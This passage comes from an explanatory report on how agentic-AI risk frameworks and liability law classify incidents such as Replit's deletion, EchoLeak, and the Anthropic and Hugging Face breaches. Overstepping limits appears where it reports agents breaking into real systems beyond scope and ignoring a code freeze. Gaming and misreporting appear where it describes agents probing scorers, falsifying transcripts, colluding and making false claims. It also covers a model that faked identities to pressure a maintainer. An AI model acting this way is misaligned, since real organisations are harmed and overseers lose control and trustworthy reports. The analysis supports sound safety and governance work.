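Other security documents use "rogue" more narrowly. Six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced on 1 May. Under "rogue agents", they discuss a compromised agent that misleads the agents around it. Microsoft's researchers were instead worried about rogue agents that someone injects into a system, according to *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025). So a rogue agent may be one that has gone wrong, one that an attacker has taken over, or one that an attacker has added to the system. A company that shares incident reports should state which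 it means.

### Safety, security and behaviour

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025, comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make worse. The possible results include agents that work for an attacker, make bad decisions or harm their users, and only the first requires an attacker.

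Even so, the best-known entries concern attacks. The new failures in the 2025 list included agent compromise and impersonation, and the older ones included prompt injection. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revised the list in June 2026, after a year of further testing. It added seven failure modes, including goal hijacking and supply chain compromise, according to Feedbagel's *Microsoft AI Red Team updates agentic AI failure taxonomy*. Those two have close counterparts in the OWASP list, ASI01 and ASI04. Red teams will probably always find more attacks than accidents because their job is to attack systems.

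The six cyber agencies sort risks into five classes:

- *Privilege*: an agent has more access than its task requires.
- *Design and configuration*: someone has set the system up insecurely, for instance by checking permissions only once, at start-up.
- *Behaviour*: an agent acts unexpectedly, causes harm or becomes exploitable.
- *Structural*: connections between agents and tools let failures spread.
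- *Accountability*: people can't trace why the system did something or who is responsible.

All four database stories fit in the behaviour class, which covers misunderstood instructions, loopholes, deception and prompt injection. The agencies' own scenario resembles the story of the employee with the grudge. A malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

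The class is too broad to help much with diagnosis, but its descriptions are specific. For specification gaming, the agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because installing them requires a restart. They also state that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or hide a vulnerability instead of reporting it. NIST's 2024 list of risks includes neither of these last two behaviours.

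### Singapore's list of outcomes

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority takes yet another approach in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The first version came out on 22 January 2026, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a guide to best practice. Version 1.5, from May, takes in feedback from more than 60 companies. It lists five kinds of harmful outcome:

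- *Erroneous actions*, such as booking a medical appointment on the wrong date.
- *Unauthorised actions*, which fall outside what the agent may do, such as skipping a required approval.
- *Biased or unfair actions*, for example in hiring or the award of grants.
- *Data breaches*, in which the agent exposes sensitive data or wrongly changes them.
- *Disruption to connected systems*, such as deleting a company's live code or flooding another service with requests.

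Most of these can have several causes, and the framework sometimes lists more than one. A data breach may happen because an attacker exploits the agent or because the agent fails to recognise that the data are sensitive. An agent may disrupt other systems because someone has compromised it or because it malfunctions. All four database deletions count as disruption, and a company could record them that way before reading any logs.

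Version 1.5 adds risks from speed and from groups of agents. People may not be able to stop an agent that acts quickly, and errors can grow as they pass from step to step. A company may lose track of how many agents it has. Agents may also misunderstand each other or pursue conflicting goals, as when one offers refunds that another blocks. They may collude without being told to, for example if rival firms' pricing agents observe each other and settle on higher prices. Many agents together may also behave in ways that nobody could predict from testing each one alone.

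Neither list includes misalignment in the sense of an agent having an unwanted goal. IMDA mentions "semantic misalignment", but uses the term for an agent misinterpreting what the user wants, which would usually be a mistake.

To manage the risks, IMDA recommends work in four dimensions:

1. *Assess and bound the risks upfront.* Choose suitable tasks, then limit the agent's tools, permissions and autonomy.
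2. *Make humans meaningfully accountable.* Assign responsibilities inside and outside the organisation, and decide which actions need a person's approval.
3. *Implement technical controls and processes.* Build in safeguards, test the agent before release, introduce it gradually and monitor it.
4. *Enable end-user responsibility.* Tell users what the agent can do and train them to supervise it without losing their own skills.

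In the first dimension, an organisation estimates how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Factors affecting severity include access to sensitive data and whether the agent's actions can be reversed. Those affecting likelihood include the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its exposure to outside systems. IMDA's list omits the agent's training, although an agent rewarded in training for gaming scores is surely more likely to do so again. IMDA notes that the list is incomplete.

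### Limiting damage without knowing the cause

Agencies, vendors and standards bodies classify agent risks quite differently but recommend much the same safeguards. One is least privilege, which limits what an agent can access. OWASP extends this to *least agency*, which also limits how much the agent may decide for itself. Other common recommendations are to have people approve consequential actions before the agent takes them, to log what happens, and to keep backups or similar arrangements so that people can reverse it.

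These safeguards cap the harm, so nobody has to know how likely each cause is. Suppose the company with the database uses ordinary software, which the agent can't change, to stop the agent from deleting more than 50 records an hour. In a day without supervision, the agent can delete at most 1,200 records (24 × 50). If a separate system makes a backup every hour, the company can restore almost all of them. The limit is the same whether the cause is a misreading, a planted email, an employee with a grudge or a gamed score.

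This works only if the agent cannot exceed the cap, so IMDA, like Nannini and colleagues, prefers limits built into software to instructions in a prompt.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company in one of IMDA's case studies, applies this idea to payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues the agent a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses are eligible and how much money it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it, whether the cause is faulty reasoning or a hostile prompt. Salaries and bank details stay inside the hardware, so the agent can't reveal them. However, an expense claim that the agent wrongly accepts could still go through if it is below the threshold.

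Dayos, a software company, applies different levels of control to the AI agent it uses for its own IT requests. It scores each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent, which needs confirmation only from the user who made the request. For another 30%, the agent investigates and proposes a solution, but an engineer must approve it. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

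Capping the damage has two limits. An agent can do some harm using only its legitimate access, as with the agent in Anthropic's comment to NIST that worked out salaries from documents it had permission to read. Some harm also can't be reversed, such as the leak of a record to outsiders, whereas a deleted record can be restored from a backup.

### When the agent misreports its actions

An attacked or mistaken agent may honestly record what it did, but a misaligned agent might not, and it might also seek access that its task doesn't require. The same safeguards can help in all three cases, but only if they don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

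| Safeguard | If the agent misreports its actions | If the agent seeks more access |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Still limits the harm, because it doesn't rely on reports | Works if the agent can't change its own permissions |
| Human approval | Works if the approver can check the action itself | Works if operators decide which actions need approval |
| Logging | Works if other software keeps the log | Works if the log covers changes in access and the agent can't alter it |
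| Rollback | Works once someone notices the damage | Works if the agent can't reach the backups |

Human approval is perhaps the weakest safeguard against false reports. Tencent's coding assistant, another of IMDA's cases, explains complicated commands in plain language before the user approves them. In the example, it also tells the user that the command will not change the database. This helps users who can't read the command, but those users also couldn't tell if the explanation was wrong.

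IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals, since a very low rate may mean that they approve everything. But a reliable agent would also produce a low rate, as would an unreliable one with convincing explanations. To distinguish these cases, someone has to compare a sample of the explanations with what happened.

Every two weeks, Dayos has a reviewer check its automatic tier by looking at a selection of the agent's written reasoning and stated confidence. IMDA warns elsewhere that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent did. The audit would be more convincing if the reviewer also looked at records from the systems the agent changed.

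The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend stricter controls on logs. Agents should have no write access to logs, a person should review any request to delete them, and several independent monitoring systems should compare the agent's reports with the system's own records. With these controls, the recruitment agent could still have rejected candidates without opening their files, but the firm would have had a second record showing that it never opened them.

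Problems can go unnoticed even when the log is accurate. The agencies acknowledge that agents produce very large logs with a lot of repetition. In one of their scenarios, an attacker misuses a purchasing agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent did take those actions.

Adding more checks does not always help. If three checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 0.1% get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if all three rely on the agent's own summary, one false summary could mislead them all. The agencies also suggest that redundant agents check each other's outputs. This will help less if the agents share a base model, because they may fail in the same way, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

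Misreporting affects rollback mainly by delaying it. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and a false report hides the damage for 40 days, the last good backup may be gone. Restoring the agent itself to an earlier version, which the agencies also recommend, helps if an update caused the problem. If the tendency came from the original training, the earlier version probably has it too.

### When the agent seeks more access

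Every cap in the database example depends on the agent's permissions staying the same, so the agencies want organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. An agent should pass authority to another agent only with prior approval, for a limited time and with a record. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when human approval is required. IMDA adds that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

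Access can also grow without any agent seeking it. The agencies mention a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only one person's. Dayos lets its agent handle requests for access automatically because the company can later revoke whatever the agent grants. But revoking access doesn't undo what someone has already read or changed.

Deciding when an agent should have more access is harder. Both IMDA and the six agencies recommend introducing agents gradually, and the agencies would let an agent do more as evaluations show good results. But the agencies say some agents may behave differently when they detect a test. For such agents, good results are weaker evidence, as with the 1,000 rehearsals of the database clean-up. The agencies suggest varying the timing and conditions of evaluations, but concede that current methods only partly reflect real use.

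An organisation can therefore limit an agent's damage without knowing why the agent might misbehave, but only while the agent's access stays fixed. Before relaxing the limits, the organisation has to decide how much the agent's good record proves, which depends on the kind of failure it is worried about.

For now, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. Many organisations have evidently gone further. The agencies note at the start of the same guidance that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

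## Five incidents sorted by each framework

The four database deletions were easy to sort because each story included its cause. After a real incident, someone has to work out the cause, usually from records that the agent's developer holds. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 left enough evidence to try sorting them. Their classification depends on what the people involved intended, what they told the agent, whether the agent recognised that it was exceeding its instructions, and whether it hid anything.

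### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs software on request. About nine days into the project, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without his permission.

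Nobody wanted the deletion, and the instruction was clear. It is less clear whether the agent knew it was breaking the instruction. Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent said it had ignored the freeze and panicked, but it wrote this only after he asked what had happened. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation that need not be true.

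Lemkin also accused the agent of lying. It had invented records of people who didn't exist, and it told him that he couldn't reverse the deletion, though he later restored the data. The screenshots are good evidence that the agent made false statements but weak evidence of a cover-up, because it may have been mistaken about the backups. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would keep test databases separate from live ones.

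### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and documents. The security company Aim Security found the flaw and published its findings in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. An attacker could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. If the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot might read the email and pass confidential information to the attacker, even if the user hadn't clicked on anything.

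This is a clear case of compromise. The user wants help with work, but the agent follows the instructions of an attacker who wants the data. Nothing suggests Copilot would have recognised the email as an attack. The user wouldn't have noticed the leak, but only because the attacker had planned it that way.

Aim Security demonstrated that the EchoLeak attack was possible. Microsoft says it affected no customers. If that is right, EchoLeak caused no harm, and the frameworks are classifying a danger that someone caught in time.

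### The espionage campaign of 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers. It had detected the campaign in mid-September and said that a small number of the attacks succeeded. It estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions.

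This is misuse because the attackers intended harm. The agent may not have recognised what it was taking part in, because the attackers posed as employees of a security firm testing its clients' defences and divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic didn't report that the agent hid anything from the attackers, though the agent sometimes told them it had obtained working passwords when it hadn't. Anthropic attributed this to hallucination.

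Almost all of this account comes from Anthropic, which published few details that outsiders could check. The link to China and the share of the work the agent did are the company's own assessments.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which led to the breaches. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve secret text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular.

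Anthropic and Irregular wanted the models to attack something, but nobody wanted them to attack real organisations. The prompt set no limits on where a model could look for the secret text. The three models responded differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
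- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems then ran. It had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

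Anthropic reports no attempt by the models to hide their actions from the evaluators. Its evidence came from the models' written reasoning, which outsiders had mostly not seen. METR was still investigating the incidents in early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included a fourth breach, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

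### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. Each agent was clearly instructed to use only the flaw it had been given. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without access to the open internet, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

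On 8 July agents began leaving each other messages on a server that supplied them with software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They started with passwords and keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and reached parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

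The two main accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. METR's reading has somewhat better support, but AI agents did the sorting, and the investigators didn't have time to check it in detail.

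Within hours, the agents had also found a general way to work out the secret text for their tasks. They didn't submit it because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first night. Instead, they spent several days trying to defeat the check they expected.

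METR found strong evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. At least one agent refused to join. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that alerted anyone.

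The agents hid things, though mostly from software. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% falsified some recorded actions, but only in small tests as far as METR could tell. Agents also tried to get around automated security checks. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. In the clearest cases, agents sent malicious files to Hugging Face with innocent-sounding descriptions.

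The evidence has limits. OpenAI decided which dates METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR writes that no important information was left out without a note. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. It was one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled the investigators.

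### Where each framework puts the incidents

Only two of the twenty classifications in the table come from a framework's own authors. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list EchoLeak as a goal hijack and Replit as a rogue agent. The other eighteen follow from the frameworks' definitions, and some are debatable.

| Incident | International AI Safety Report | EU AI Act | NIST | OWASP's agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
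| Replit | Malfunction (reliability) | Outside the high-risk uses | Unreliable system; harm to security without an attacker | Rogue agents |
| EchoLeak | Both malfunction and malicious use | Cybersecurity, but only if the assistant serves a high-risk use | Attack through hostile data | Agent goal hijack |
| Espionage campaign | Malicious use | Systemic risk (large-scale cyberattacks) | Information security in the 2024 profile; outside the 2026 request | No close match; tool misuse is the nearest |
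| Anthropic's evaluations | Malfunction (reliability) | Systemic risk, if any (loss of control) | Harm to security without an attacker | Tool misuse; perhaps rogue agents for Opus 4.7 |
| Hugging Face | Malfunction, between reliability and loss of control | Systemic risk (loss of control) | Harm to security without an attacker, through specification gaming | Rogue agents |

The frameworks come closest to agreeing on EchoLeak, because an outsider's instructions are easy to identify as the cause. They also mostly agree that the espionage campaign was misuse. OWASP's list has no good category for the campaign, because the list was written for organisations protecting their own agents, and Claude Code was doing what its users wanted.

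The frameworks disagree more about the Replit case. It is a reliability failure under the International AI Safety Report, while OWASP puts it in the category for misalignment and concealment. The difference depends on how the agent's false statements are interpreted. If they were errors, tool misuse would be the better OWASP category, and the only evidence of concealment is one customer's screenshots. The EU AI Act barely covers the case, although it is the only one of the five incidents in which an agent destroyed its own user's data.

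The espionage campaign and the misconfigured evaluations are far apart in the table, but in both cases Claude attacked real organisations while acting on false information. In the campaign, attackers told Claude that it was carrying out authorised security tests. In the evaluations, Anthropic told it that its targets were simulated. The first counts as malicious use and the second as a malfunction only because the attackers intended harm and Anthropic did not. That distinction is sensible for assigning blame, but a developer who wants to prevent either incident faces the same problem of getting a model to check whether its targets are real and whether it has permission to attack them.

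### When people and the model both contributed

The Hugging Face case is the hardest to classify, because people made mistakes and the agents also pursued a score. OpenAI found that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The attack might not have happened without these apparently impossible tasks.

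OpenAI also had warnings. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it, and others soon began doing the same. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the software server. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, a day before the new message board appeared.

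The pursuit of the score also had a human cause. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI reports that such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model, as did attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems.

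A form with a single box for the cause can't record all this. One example comes from the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes the Anthropic breaches as a malfunction due to misconfigured test environments. The label is accurate but leaves out that Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real target. An AI system wrote the summary, and the monitor warns that its entries aren't official OECD views.

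NIST's 2026 request handles the Hugging Face case better than the other frameworks do, since it names specification gaming and doesn't require an attacker. But it is mainly about organisations securing their own agents. Hugging Face was on the other side. It disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected its own agents to it only on 20 July. For those four days, the same event was an attack by an unknown outsider in one company's records and hadn't yet appeared in the other's. (Whether any law obliged OpenAI to report it is a separate question.)

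Even "the pursuit of a score" may be too simple. Reed and colleagues distinguish *goal autonomy*, which they say only the human user has, from *solution autonomy*, the freedom to choose the means, which the user grants to the agent. Most of what happened at Hugging Face fits solution autonomy, because the agents were looking for a way to pass a test that people had set. However, METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agreed to end its run early for the group, though it had a large budget left. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this. OpenAI thinks the habit of cooperating spread from training in which agents had an official tool for working together. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean a user chose the resulting goal.

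### Engineering failure or early misalignment

Anthropic judges its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). It argues that the models did what the test asked while mistaken about where they were, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. It concedes that the distinction between the two kinds of failure isn't perfectly sharp.

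Others read the Hugging Face break-in similarly. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security consultancy IANS, points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the signs the company missed. The programmer Simon Willison calls the break-in an accident in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which reconstructs the events from OpenAI's own presentation.

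"Accidental" accurately describes the people's role, but it is harder to defend for the agents, which pursued the break-in for days. An innocent explanation of the agents' behaviour was more convincing in July, when less was known. Fortune (2026) suggested then that the models might not have considered their behaviour cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may well be right, since one agent held back from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds. But METR's reading of the transcripts contradicted Fortune's suggestion about cheating.

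OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI's technical report calls this "an outlier scenario" produced by impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence, draws a much stronger conclusion, calling the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

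These readings can be tested by keeping the model the same and changing its surroundings, as OpenAI did after the incident. In preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when it had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This favours the engineering reading, or at least shows that ordinary precautions can greatly reduce that tendency. But the risk wouldn't necessarily fall by the same factor, because one agent can lead others into an attack. At Hugging Face, a single agent found and shared the first working passwords, and hundreds of others followed. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

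The other test is to keep the surroundings the same and change the model. A case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, comes close to this. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the institute's test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain this.

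*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes one of these runs, in which the model failed to get into the simulated network and turned to a real software project. It submitted malicious code and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed. Deceiving a person goes further than most of what METR found at Hugging Face, where the agents mainly tried to fool a scorer.

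Anthropic then restarted four models from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and the other three did so in 0% to 13%. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because the starting point came from a run in which Mythos 5 had gone on to attack. But the test environment was similar for all four models, so it can't easily explain a difference this large.

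The institute also found that Mythos 5 often treated real targets as simulated to justify continuing, despite repeated information that they were real people outside the test. This weakens Anthropic's defence of the earlier breaches. A false belief excuses a model that has been misled, but less so if the model tends to form that belief whenever it would justify continuing, as Mythos 5 seems to have done when it concluded that the year 2026 must be fake.

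The engineering reading fits Anthropic's original incidents reasonably well, except for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and kept going. It also explains how OpenAI's agents got out and why nobody stopped them for so long. It doesn't explain why so many agents took part in an attack they had recognised as out of scope, which the misalignment reading explains better. This is misalignment in a fairly modest sense, because the agents were trying to pass a test and help one another, and neither report found signs of a plan that extended beyond the evaluations.

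Cotra's warning is about what more capable systems might do, which is harder to judge from this evidence. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautioned after Anthropic's July announcement that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. The institute's findings have since added to the evidence, but they involve a model from one of the same two companies.

According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that investigations of this kind should also examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR's work on Hugging Face covered neither question. METR also couldn't run replays like the ones Anthropic ran on Mythos 5, because OpenAI had shut down the research model and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

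## Whether consumer protection and liability law mostly address accidents

After an incident, the people who lost something may want compensation. Liability law determines when one party has to pay for another's loss, and consumer protection law stops companies from misleading their customers or treating them unfairly. Both are much older than AI agents. One can argue that they deal mostly with accidents:

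1. This law compensates identifiable victims for damage that has already happened.
2. Most such damage from agents so far comes from errors.
3. The gravest harms from misalignment may be too large to compensate, may have no victim at first, or may occur inside the company that develops the system.
4. The law therefore mostly addresses accidents.

The argument is correct that some harms escape consumer protection and liability law because of their size, or because nobody outside the developer has suffered yet. But these are not necessarily the harms caused by misalignment. A court usually doesn't need to know whether an agent made a mistake or pursued an unwanted aim, and many accidents go uncompensated too.

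A victim who sues for *negligence* has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. In a *product liability* claim, the victim has to show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. A few very dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, carry *strict liability*, so whoever does them pays for the damage however careful they were.

### Product liability in the EU

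The EU's rules on defective products date from 1985, and it was unclear how far they covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces them for products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought forward by one day. Member states have to turn the directive into national law by 9 December. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had done so by June, though ten other countries had published drafts.

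Under the new Directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own name. If the defect lies in the model inside the agent, the victim can generally claim from the model's maker as well. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

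A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The test covers only safety, so an agent isn't defective just because it writes dull emails. Courts consider what the public at large may expect, including from a product that keeps learning after it is sold. Warning users in the manual isn't enough to make a defective product safe.

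Only natural persons can claim, which excludes companies, and they can claim for three types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

Lost money, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't by themselves give rise to a claim under the Directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The Directive will not change that, because it makes the seller of a branded agent liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. Customers may have other rights, for instance under a contract, but many everyday errors by agents cost only money.

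The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Because manufacturers know far more about their products than victims do, the Directive requires courts to presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the damage came from an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use. The standard example is a glass bottle that explodes. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

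### Four causes under one test

To see what this means for agents, suppose that a family has an agent that organises the photographs on its home computer. One evening the agent deletes ten years of pictures, and there is no backup. The four causes from the database example would probably have these results:

| Cause | Likely result under the Directive |
|---|---|
| The agent mistakes the originals for duplicates | Defective, and perhaps an obvious malfunction |
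| A hidden instruction in an email makes the agent delete them | Defective if the agent was less secure than the public may expect; the attacker's part doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability |
| An angry relative with access tells the agent to delete them | Probably not defective, because the agent did what an authorised user asked |
| The manufacturer scored the agent on free disk space, and deleting photographs raised its score | Defective; a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm |

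Consumer protection and liability law would treat an agent that games its score much like one that makes an honest mistake. Only misuse is clearly different, and even then the family could argue that an agent should ask for confirmation before it deletes everything.

An agent's behaviour after the deletion matters more than its reasons for the deletion. If it falsely reports that the hard disk failed, the family may not realise that it has a claim. The family has three years to sue from when it knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. But the right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product went on the market, even if the family still doesn't know these facts.

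Concealment could also help the manufacturer in court. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. The defence looks weak for specification gaming, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have shown how common it is. It looks stronger for a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. In that case, a court would have to decide whether the defect is this model's hidden tendency, which perhaps nobody could have found, or the well-known risk that models have such tendencies.

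The Directive lets member states remove this defence for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it. A country that did so for AI agents would remove the main difference in how the law treats mistakes and concealed misalignment.

### The five incidents again

The Directive would have done little for the victims of the five incidents from 2025 and 2026, even if all five had happened in the EU after December 2026. Lemkin used his database for work, so Replit would owe him nothing under these rules. EchoLeak could have leaked data, which does not count as destroying it. The targets of the espionage campaign, the misconfigured tests and the Hugging Face attack were organisations rather than individuals. The only possible exception is a private individual whose computer was one of the 15 that ran Mythos 5's malicious package, if that computer lost personal files or was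 otherwise damaged.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have a further defence for its internal research model, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. "Putting into service" means the first commercial use in the EU of a product that wasn't on the market. A company that used an unreleased model in its own business in Europe might be liable, while one that only tested it in California probably wouldn't be.

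So even accidents mostly fall outside the Directive when they happen at work. It was meant to protect people from unsafe products, and it covers harm to their bodies, belongings and private files.

### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped businesses too. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, and Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) describes it as an attempt to strengthen the procedural protection of people who sue outside a contract. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The victim would still have had to show that someone was at fault.

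The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). National law in each of the 27 member states therefore still governs claims based on fault.

The Hugging Face attack has reopened the question of whether to bring back the EU's AI liability rules. The European Parliament debated it on 22 October 2026, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm like any other manufacturer, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides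 a full set of rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, takes much the same view in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

Kokalari's reply doesn't address part of the complaint, because the AI Act doesn't give companies a right to compensation when an agent damages their systems.

In October 2026, the UK's Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, proposed extending the country's product rules by counting software and AI systems as products. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), a final report is expected in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate.

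### A tribunal, a statute, a bill and an inquiry

North America has no equivalent of the new Directive, and most of its law that would apply to agents is old. The best-known decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a chatbot error that the International AI Safety Report lists as an example of hallucination. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel.

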